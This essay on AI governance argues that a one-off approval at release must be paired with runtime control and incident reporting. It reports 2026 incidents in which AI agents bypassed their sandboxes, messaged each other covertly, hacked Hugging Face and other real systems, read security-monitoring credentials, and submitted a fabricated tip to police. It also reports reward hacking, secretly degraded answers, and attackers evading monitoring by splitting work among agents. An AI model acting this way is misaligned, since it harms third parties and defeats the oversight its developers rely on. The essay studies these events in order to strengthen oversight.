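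Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest treating a model's test result as an upper bound on how well a deployed system will do. Their own experiment seems to contradict this, because the right prompt raised Opus's score for helping users check answers to almost five times its score with the plain prompt. A result for the model alone may be too high or too low, and the deployer can't tell which without testing the system.

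New tools are the hardest case for the reply, because much of the possible harm comes from the tool. A model that misreads the age of a roof in a chat gives a wrong answer, but the same mistake by the insurer's agent can commit the company to a $500,000 policy. Testers who remove every safeguard in March still can't test the model with a tool that the insurer won't write until October.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of how agents fail the people who use them, found that configuration shaped the failures it collected more often than the model's competence did. The important factors were how much the agent did between contacts with the user, whether it contacted the user before the step with real consequences, and whether anyone could undo that step. In an ordinary case, nobody at the insurer reads the application before the agent issues the policy, and the agent has no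 permission to cancel the policy afterwards.

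## Why approving a configuration is not enough

Suppose that somebody did all this work. A tester ran the insurer's 192 configurations, rejected the bad ones and approved the one that the underwriting agent now uses, with its exact prompt, tools, limits and scaffold. Suppose too that the model version never changes. The approval would still leave open how the agent will behave next month, for four separate reasons:

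- Some failures are too rare to turn up in tests.
- Steps that are harmless one at a time can do harm in combination.
- The facts behind an approval can change.
- The agent may have to deal with other agents that nobody tested it with.

The first of these is arithmetic. The evidence for the other three comes mostly from constructed examples and simulations.

### Ten thousand clean runs

Suppose that the agent fails with the same probability p on every run, and that one run has no influence on another. The chance that a single run is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean record would take remarkable luck. By the usual convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that survives satisfies

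(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples above 30, to surgeons who might take a record without complications to mean zero risk. Drug regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

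After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. For an agent that runs a million times a day, that is 300 failures a day. The true figure may be zero, but the tests can't rule out 300. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million clean runs. At 90 seconds each, 100 copies of the agent would need about a month to complete them, and the tester would have to start again after a change to the prompt.

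The insurer is in a more comfortable position. If it handles 500 applications a day, 10,000 clean test runs limit the failure rate to about one a week. The insurer can probably accept that if a failure means a slightly wrong price. But a failure with a probability of one in 100,000 would go undetected in 10,000 test runs nine times out of ten. If that failure cost $1 billion, the average loss would be $10,000 per run.

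Even the 3/n bound is optimistic, because it assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Ten runs of each of 100 sample applications make 1,000 runs but cover only 100 houses. If the agent's mistakes depend mainly on the house, the bound is closer to 3/100 than 3/1,000. And once an applicant finds a wording that gets a bad house accepted, others can copy it, and the failure rate rises although the agent hasn't changed.

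The definition of failure also matters. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries, as above, and finds that comparisons between models change when it counts every failure to refuse instead of only harmful answers.

### Getting more from the same tests

Researchers have found ways to estimate the risk of rare failures before they occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the risk at full scale from a small set of test queries, assuming that future queries will resemble past ones. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses an altered version of the model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration to estimate the original's failure rate. These methods help with failures that somebody has thought to specify.

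*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for dealing with failures that nobody has thought of. The method keeps a running upper limit on the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure. Testers can check the limit after every session and stop when it is low enough, without invalidating the statistics.

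Li and colleagues tried their method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had found 538 kinds of failure. The method sets an upper limit on the chance that the next session will bring a new kind of failure, and it took 3,045 sessions on average to get that limit below 10%. The method also requires that the test tasks match real use or differ from it in a known way. It counts trivial and disastrous failures alike, and Li and colleagues accept that no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm from unseen failures if an extremely rare one can do unlimited damage.

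OpenAI has tried to forecast how often its own models will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted misbehaviour in these replies and, after release, compared the forecast with the real rate. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but occurred at a rate of 35.2.

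This is much better evidence about real use than a benchmark score, but it can't reliably detect new misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than about 0.003% of replies, or 30 a day at a million replies a day. The study also left out traffic through the API, which is how the insurer uses its model.

### Permitted steps, forbidden whole

An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of twenty steps can follow 10^20 different paths. Checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years. Even the insurer's agent, with three tools and a limit of forty steps, has 3^40 possible sequences of tool calls, or about 10^19, not counting differences in what it writes in each call.

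These numbers are less alarming than they look, because agents don't choose at random and most of the paths are pointless, such as opening the same application forty times. If the danger of a path were the sum of the dangers of its steps, a tester could check the ten actions one by one and ignore the paths.

Some harms arise only when permitted actions are combined. Suppose a hospital's agent may read medical records, because doctors ask it about their patients, and may send email to outsiders, because it books appointments at other clinics. Each permission is reasonable. But if the agent reads a patient's record and then emails an outsider, it may have disclosed the record, and inspecting either step alone would not reveal that. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) uses almost the same example, a database read followed by an external email.

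The insurer's agent has no email tool, but its tool for issuing policies sends documents to the customer. If the agent searches past claims on the house and copies a previous owner's details into those documents, it discloses them through a tool the insurer never thought of as a way to send messages.

### A check before each action

Runtime control is a check on an agent's proposed action at the moment the agent is about to take it. Kaptein and colleagues describe each rule that such a check applies as a function:

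π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

- A is the agent's identity, with whatever the organisation has recorded about it, such as its purpose and owner.
- P is the path so far: the steps the agent has completed, with their inputs and outputs.
- s* is the action that the agent proposes to take next.
- Σ is the state of the organisation, meaning relevant facts that this agent's own path may not contain, such as which confidential data another agent has seen.

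The function returns the probability that the proposed action would break the rule. It must always return the same answer for the same inputs, so that an auditor can later reproduce the decision.

In the hospital, a rule might label everything the agent reads with a sensitivity from 0 to 10 and score each outgoing email by dividing the highest label so far by 10. An email that scores 0 before the agent opens a record would score 0.8 after the agent reads a record labelled 8.

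When several rules apply, the software combines their scores into v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)..., the probability that the action breaks at least one of them. If one rule scores the email at 0.8 and a second scores it at 0.1, v is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82. The software lets the action through, pauses it (perhaps to ask a person) or blocks it, depending on thresholds that the organisation sets. Blocking everything would minimise violations but prevent useful work, so the aim is to get as much useful work as possible out of all the organisation's agents while keeping the expected number of violations within a budget.

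The combined score is a true probability only if the rules' violations are independent. Two rules that detect the same problem and each score it 0.5 would give a combined score of 0.75, although there is only one problem. Kaptein and colleagues also accept that nobody yet has the labelled records needed to turn such scores into real probabilities.

Static permissions are a special case of this function. They return 0 if the action's type is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't, and ignore the path, the action's content and the state of the organisation. The paper's abstract also calls prompts a special case, but its main text says they are "not a case at all". The main text seems right, because a prompt only changes which actions the model is likely to propose and never evaluates a proposed action. An instruction never to email patient data might cut attempts to do so from one run in a hundred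 to one in ten thousand, but it would not block the remaining attempts.

Runtime control only has to examine the path the agent is on, not all 10^20 possible paths. It usually needs just a few facts about that path, such as whether the agent has read restricted data, whether a person has approved the action and how many steps the agent has taken.

Kaptein and colleagues argue from logic that enforcing a rule about earlier steps requires a record of those steps. They sorted eight sample rules and found that software could apply three before a task began, such as a ban on running outside permitted hours, while the other five depended on what happened during the task. They also described a working product from Kyvvu, a company that two of them work for. They ran no experiments, so they don't establish how often agents break such rules or how much legitimate work the checks would block. They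 acknowledge that an agent that can write and run code may be able to send an email without calling the email tool, and that an agent could plan a path just under the thresholds if it understood the scoring.

### When the facts change after approval

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claims agent that may approve payouts below $5,000 without a senior employee's review. The agent approves a payout of $4,800, but before the money goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when given and is still on file, so software that checks only whether an approval exists will make the payment.

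A simple check of the amount just before payment would also catch this case, as Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge. Their second example is harder. A commercial property with an insured value of $8.2 million breaches the insurer's guidelines in three ways, which an agent's summary reduces to "one material issue". A junior underwriter approves the case without the authority to do so. A senior underwriter then reviews all three breaches and properly approves the case. Before the agent issues the policy, an inspector reports a fourth breach, which the senior underwriter's approval did not take into account.

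Bhadane and colleagues propose storing, with each approval, the facts, rules and authority it relied on. New information goes into a log that nobody can edit. If an entry changes any of the stored items, the approval lapses, and it stays lapsed even if the old value later returns. An unrelated entry, such as a customer's new phone number, does not affect the approval. The software checks the approval again immediately before the agent's action takes effect.

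The designers tested their system on 42 cases they had written themselves, using scripts in place of a live agent. They compared it with a system they had built to check each action only once, so the size of the difference in results means little. Of 23 actions that should not have gone through, 15 took effect under the comparison system and one under theirs. Their system's one failure is more interesting. A fact changed after the software had sent the action but before the outside system completed it.

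The new design also sent more proposed actions to a human, 14 of 43 compared with five for the simpler system, and it held up one harmless case. Because most of the cases contained faults, neither rate predicts what an insurer would see. Two of the researchers give email addresses at a domain named after runtime control, so they may have a commercial interest in the technique.

The design also protects only against changes that somebody has listed and that reach the log in time. If the owner of the shared claims database began recording water leaks by building instead of by flat, the agent's prices for flats would go wrong, even though its weights, prompt, tools and limits were exactly the ones the tester approved. No check would lapse unless the insurer had recorded the database's format as something the approval depended on.

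### Approved agents in groups

A test of one agent may also be a poor guide to what several will do together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In one version a single agent wrote the program, and in the other a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that ran on the same model.

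With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and one point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Neither a model's single-agent result nor its team result on one task would have predicted its team result on the other.

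Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they often never saw the patients it missed. When they did notice a problem, they were less likely to fix it, usually because it lay outside their own part. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap but explained the recommender gap much less clearly.

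The most reliable fix was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, let it change any part, and have the manager write a safety specification first. Adding a group chat or having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

The study covers only Claude models. It also compares teams with single agents on a task with conflicting goals, so the teams that missed more patients also spent less. They made a different trade-off, though according to the task description it would be fatal for the patients they missed. A team is also a configuration, and anyone who tested the whole team would have seen the gap. These results therefore count against approving agents separately, but much less against approving a team after testing it as a unit.

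A group of AI agents is hard to test as a whole when the agents belong to different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares one agent serving every user with a group in which each user has their own agent. It uses 77 scenarios in four simulated settings: a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for merging software changes before a deadline. The groups did worse overall in every setting.

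In the computing budget scenario, groups of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent achieved 64%. As the groups grew from four agents to sixteen, fewer of the agents did anything. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking. Groups in which this happened usually scored higher than others in the same scenario, so a group can score well even when its agents treat individual users badly.

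The researchers used AI models to write the scenarios and did not check the AI judge's rulings on consent against human rulings. The main results are more trustworthy because the researchers scored those outcomes mechanically from logs.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a small result that shows why testing individual agents can miss this. Groups of nine agents had to divide themselves between options to complete eight jobs. The agents in a group all saw the same number in their prompts in one condition, and different numbers in the other. The model Sol chose option A almost equally often in both conditions, 160 and 158 times out of 216. But nine groups completed all eight jobs when the numbers differed, and none did when they matched. A tester who measured only how often an agent chose option A would have found almost no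 difference between the conditions.

Attackers can also exploit groups of agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an espionage campaign, reported in 2025, in which attackers got past Anthropic's monitoring by splitting harmful work among several agents. The function above includes Σ because a rule that examines one agent's path at a time would cover only that agent's harmless-looking piece.

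### Don't permissions already do this?

Permissions are part of the configuration, and they apply on every call. The insurer's agent can't issue a $600,000 policy on its own because the software that issues policies will block it. No number of clean test runs can give that assurance, since the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs, about 3/n, never reaches zero. This is an argument for setting tight permissions and approving them once, with no further checks.

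Removing permissions is a good way to prevent harms that consist of a single recognisable action, and probably the cheapest. An agent with no payment tool and no other route to the payment system cannot make a payment, whatever instructions it receives from its prompt or an attacker. An insurer should remove every unnecessary permission before considering more elaborate controls.

An agent can cause harm using only the permissions it needs for its work. The insurer's agent has to be able to issue policies, so it can issue one for $500,000 after misreading the age of a roof. A limit on each policy doesn't limit the total, and the agent could cover one large building with several smaller policies, much as Llama 3.1 split a forbidden payment in two. The hospital could have one agent read records and another send email, but the first would have to pass something to the second for any work to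 get done, and it might pass the record. Permissions also don't lapse when an estimate changes, and the insurer's permissions don't bind a broker's agent.

Paliskara and colleagues happen to have tested a permission against a runtime check. In their group orders, an agent often checked out before it had read a message about what another user wanted. They took orders that had gone wrong and reran them:

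| Change to the group | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain rerun) | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No checkout while the agent has unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

The figures are the share of reruns that followed the user's request. Restricting who could check out made almost no difference, presumably because the lead could also act before reading its messages. The runtime check addressed that fault.

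Runtime checks aren't always the best remedy, though. In the clinic, researchers studied how groups of Opus 5 agents failed and then wrote better instructions, which alone raised the groups' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Instructions can't enforce anything, but they may prevent more failures than an enforced rule.

A defender of one-off approval could reply that the insurer should put the runtime check in the configuration too. A tester could then approve a rule that blocks outgoing email after the agent has read a medical record. This reply is fair and narrows the disagreement a good deal. The tester can confirm that the rule exists and works on sample cases. But the rule's decisions will depend on events that haven't happened yet, and a tester who approves the configuration relies on the insurer every day to keep the log complete, label new kinds of data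 and decide the cases that the rule refers to a person.

Even then, the check can only enforce rules that somebody has written down. In the misread roof example, the insurer could require an inspection report before the agent issues any policy above $250,000. The software can verify that a report is on file, where it came from, and whether it gives the same roof date as the application. If both documents contain the same wrong date, the agent will still issue the policy.

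## When the gate is too late and when it is essential

The insurer's troubles with its agent all began after the developer released the model in March. Other harms happen before release, while a model is still inside the company that built it, and a release gate can't prevent those either. But the gate is the last chance to stop an open-weight model. A gate's value therefore depends on when a harm can happen and whether anyone can limit or undo it afterwards.

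### Harm before release

Crash tests for cars and choking-hazard checks for toys make sense because, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* pointed out in January 2025, those products mainly endanger the people who buy them. A powerful AI model can endanger the public before anyone has bought it. A thief might copy the weights, an employee might secretly use the model for private ends, or an AI agent working inside the company might pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers.

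If a company stops using a model internally, it ends the risk from that use, but someone could still steal the weights. METR therefore regards training a model as much harder to reverse than using it or offering it through an API.

*Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives the leak of Meta's LLaMA as an example of a model getting out by accident. The example is weaker than it looks, because Meta had already shared LLaMA with selected researchers before the leak.

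METR wants companies to test for dangerous abilities before their staff use a model widely, and to forecast those abilities before training, so that they don't build a model they can't handle. It also wants better protection for weights, monitoring of internal use, and published policies that outsiders can check. It still considers testing at release probably necessary to guard against misuse by customers.

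In early 2025 much of this was prediction. The summer of 2026 supplied cases.

### The Hugging Face breach

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to one of them, Internal Model 1.

OpenAI ran these models in isolated computing environments, many of them without internet access or any permitted way for agents to contact one another. The agents bypassed both limits and began to share their findings. In July, during a test of how well models exploit software flaws, some of them searched other people's systems for the answers. They broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also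 broke into OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. In late May one team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it and restarted the tests, but the people in charge of the repair did not know about the message board.

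Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own servers. When it announced the breach on July 16, it did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents on July 20, nearly eight weeks after the first sighting.

A release gate would not have helped, because Internal Model 1 was never going to reach one and GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, had already been released.

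Controls that OpenAI already had might have done more. Its software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble covered most of the work of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because the company had since improved its monitors, knowing what had happened.

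OpenAI also found that the ordinary ChatGPT scaffold and system prompt could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. Gringras's scaffolds had no comparable effect, though OpenAI's figure covers only one behaviour on one test.

A monitor did raise an alert in June, but people let the test go on, so better monitoring wouldn't have been enough. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It has also written clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

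Some sceptics think the episode has been oversold. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but accepts that software can do terrible damage without a will. The dispute about volition hardly matters for deciding where oversight should apply, because either way somebody else's servers were broken into and the company responsible was the last to know.

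### Anthropic's reviews

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open. In their written reasoning, the models mostly treated the systems they found as part of the exercise.

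Of the three models, an older one carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases, which seems right.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. By late July, the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had still noticed nothing. A later search found a fourth incident, from January.

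Anthropic concluded that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. It had left them off on purpose, as testers often do when measuring capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute did the same in its own tests and reported an incident on August 4. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the internet, where the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

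The most informative tests before release are run with the safeguards off, and those tests caused the damage. A law that requires more of them will probably cause more incidents unless it also specifies how testers must contain the models.

Anthropic has written such rules itself. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It has now asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep them off the internet by default, check this before each evaluation, monitor runs as they happen, and end any that go out of bounds. The rules are sensible, but they let the company set conditions for its examiners, presumably including government ones, and a statute could set those conditions instead.

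Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models while it worked on these measures. Under a bill that lets a release go ahead when the review is late, such a pause would use up the testers' time.

### A false tip to the police

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, were milder. Claude models had submitted forms they shouldn't have, worked around restrictions to reach data, and run commands on a server with a basic flaw. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, told the agencies concerned, and judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

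In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out practice tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, writing that it might have information about an unsolved murder. It had made the information up. The tip went to the site's spam and never reached investigators, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

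Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to* reports, from the police statement, that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay lasted 81 days, and Anthropic didn't know what its model had done for the first 72. A shorter legal deadline for reporting would have affected only the last nine days, but closer monitoring might have shortened the first 72.

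A stricter release gate would probably not have helped here either. Customers had been using Haiku 4.5 since 2025, and a tester would have had to think to check what the model did with a form on a police website.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Its new detection tools blocked all the reported cases in the company's tests, but those tests were easy because it already knew about the cases.

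### Disclosing internal use

Outsiders know most of this because the companies chose to publish it. Existing rules call for less disclosure. SB 53 makes large developers send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's Code calls for a description of how a developer has used its model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that neither specifies what a developer should reveal about internal deployment.

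Their proposal covers a model's capabilities, its uses, the safeguards around it and the rules for staff. A developer would say, for example, whether its agents usually run for seconds or for days without a person steering them. It would also report what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and whether it has tested its own monitors by trying to fool them. It would report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

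Some of these answers would help competitors, and a description of the monitoring could help people evade it. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish only summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outside reviewers. They have some evidence that this kind of access works. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses.

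Their definition, though, covers only models that do "privileged" work inside a company, such as writing its code or running its evaluations. They chose it to include released models that the company also uses for such work, which improves on definitions limited to models that only the developer's staff can use. But Internal Model 1 was taking a test when it broke into Hugging Face, and taking a test is arguably not privileged work. A disclosure rule meant to catch the next such case should explicitly cover models under training and evaluation.

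### Weights that nobody can recall

All these models ran on computers that somebody could shut down. OpenAI deactivated Internal Model 1, encrypted it and cut off its researchers' access, according to OpenAI (2026). It could not have done that if it had published the weights.

Once an open-weight model has been downloaded, officials can still prosecute people who misuse it or act against firms that host copies. But nobody can monitor every copy, fix a fault in all of them or withdraw the model, so the check before release is the last check on the model itself.

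The check before release has to be stricter for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because attackers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards for as little as $200, by CFG's estimate. Reviewers therefore have to judge the model with its safeguards removed.

Because a capability score is only a lower bound, somebody may also work out, a year after release, how to get much better help with a pathogen from the same weights. The developer can add a filter that afternoon if the model is hosted, but can do nothing if the weights are public. Reviewers therefore need a wider margin of safety for open weights, and near the frontier that margin may be so wide that no model passes. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, warn that the bar could be "prohibitively high".

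Defenders would lose a lot without open-source models, which they can run on their own machines without sending confidential logs to another company or having a filter refuse questions about an attack. By the time OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face had already begun to contain the July intrusion and reconstruct what had happened, using its own open-source models. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that every defender should have broad access to AI. OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its hosted models. This may suit a well-known company better than a small, unvetted hospital.

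Another issue is who controls AI if only a few companies can offer the best models. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that capture and centralised control are the biggest danger, because people will get most of their information through AI. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) contrasts his view with that of Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who fears that superintelligent AI built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong.

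LeCun's worry complicates a common argument for caution. Reviewers can reverse a wrong refusal of an open release a month later, but they can't take back a wrong approval. That favours refusal when the tests are inconclusive. But refusing every strong open model could leave a few companies entrenched, and that may be hard to reverse too.

Foreign releases limit what this gate can do, as they limit any national testing law. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open ones, will soon be about as capable as the models behind the July breach. If the United States refuses a release and a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model six months later, the refusal delays access to that capability by only six months. That delay does lasting good only if people use it to prepare.

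How much they can prepare depends on the danger. Companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used a private version of Mythos to find and repair flaws in their software. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' head start might have been all such defenders needed, and six months would be generous. Vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for spotting new pathogens take much longer, so refusing a model on biological grounds achieves little if governments start preparing only when the dangerous model appears. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want that work to start now, along with tests designed for open models. They expect that if officials have neither when an alarming model arrives, the security agencies will persuade political leaders that a ban is the only option.

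### Models the developer still runs

A developer can restrict a hosted model or switch it off, so wrongly approving or wrongly blocking one at the gate does less harm. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, the administration forced Fable 5 offline in June and blocked the public release of OpenAI's newest model, then lifted both measures by the end of the month.

Fable 5 shows how finely a developer can adjust a hosted model. When the system passed a risky request to a weaker model, it told the user. But Fortune (2026) reported that for some requests from AI researchers and developers, the model gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't.

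Hidden restrictions also undermine testing by customers. If the developer secretly weakened some answers to the insurer's agent, the insurer's test results would no longer describe the agent it was running, and the insurer would not know to repeat the tests.

Controlling a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. In one of the incidents Anthropic reported in July, a Claude model put a malicious program on a public software site. The site's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. The insurer can usually correct a badly priced policy the next week, but if a model has given somebody a workable method for making a pathogen, switching the model off an hour later won't help.

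A gate is still worth having for a hosted model if one bad answer could do lasting harm, but it is worth much less where harm builds up slowly enough for the developer to notice and intervene.

### Resilience, the gate, or both

People who accept most of these facts still disagree about where to put the effort.

One camp wants to regulate particular uses of AI and make society harder to hurt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited mainly by how fast people and organisations change. They favour a broad range of defences and call resilience the most neglected of them. Their argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by two of them for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares AI with electricity and the internet instead of treating it as a new species. They don't oppose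 testing before release, which can be one of their defences, but they don't make it central.

The 2026 incidents provide some good evidence for this camp. Hugging Face caught the agents before OpenAI did, the police site's spam filter stopped the false tip, and the software site removed the malicious program. None of these defences depended on knowing which model was responsible or whether it had passed a test, so they would also work against foreign, stolen and unreleased models. But two of Anthropic's victims noticed nothing. And the software companies that repaired their flaws with Mythos had time to do so because Anthropic held the model back. Their resilience depended on a gate, although Anthropic had imposed it on itself.

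Others would rely mainly on the gate. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for models to be proven safe before release, as new drugs are, and the MONITOR Act's approval rule comes closest to this in Congress. This position is practical because about five companies build frontier models, few enough for officials to inspect, while any number of firms like the insurer build systems on them. Officials can also act before anyone gets hurt.

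A gate at release misses what happens earlier, though, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins think that some of the most serious future risks may come from internal deployment. Supporters could require tests before internal use, as the SAFE AI Act would. But Internal Model 1 caused harm while OpenAI was still finding out what it could do. CFG would have governments decide which systems are too dangerous to develop. Those decisions would have to rest on forecasts, because a model can't be tested before it exists.

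METR, CFG, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins all want some combination of governing AI at release and in use. This is the most defensible position and the easiest to agree with, because it leaves open how to divide a limited budget. Leicht and Phillips-Robins, who are more specific than most, would start with CAISI's voluntary reviews, add the tests for open models and the biological defences, and ask Congress for money and hiring powers without waiting for it to act.

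### Does oversight in use weaken the case for a gate?

The evidence about configurations and rare failures undermines the claim that an approved model is safe. Only in some cases does it also mean that the gate matters less than its supporters think, as the invented numbers below illustrate.

Suppose that a release gate catches 70 of every 100 dangerous faults in a model. Suppose too that oversight in use, extended to work inside the company, catches 80% of the faults that reach it before they do serious harm. This is how many of the 100 would go on to do serious harm:

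| Where the model is | No checks | Gate only | Oversight in use only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still inside the company | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Hosted, after release | 100 | 30 | 20 | 6 |
| Open-weight, after release | 100 | 30 | 100 | 30 |

For a hosted model, the gate cuts the number of faults from 20 to 6. If oversight in use improved until it caught 95% of faults, the gate would cut the number only from 5 to 1.5. Good oversight in use therefore weakens the case for a gate on hosted models, and a government with such oversight could reasonably accept a shorter review or a looser standard. Whether catching the last 3.5 faults is worth a delay depends on what they are, since a pathogen would justify a long wait but mispriced houses would not.

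Better oversight in use does not make the release gate less important for open-weight models. People will run these models in set-ups that no tester tried, and nobody will be able to correct the result, so the argument from configurations calls for a stricter gate.

The table assumes that the two checks miss different faults, but they may miss the same ones. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test might also behave well whenever it detects a monitor. In the worst case, the gate misses every fault that the monitors miss. Both checks together would then let through 20 faults on a hosted model instead of 6, the same number as oversight in use alone.

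Checks are less likely to fail together if different people run them on different evidence. For example, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the company's fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of test records in which a model had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

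## Learning what happens in use

Oversight in use works only if someone finds out what a system has done and tells a person who can act on it. In the summer of 2026, this depended mostly on what developers chose to look for and publish. Three US states now require part of this by law, the EU has a broader requirement that has not yet taken effect, and outside assessors have started to work inside developers' offices.

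### Reporting an incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Under the text in AGORA, the report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

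New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

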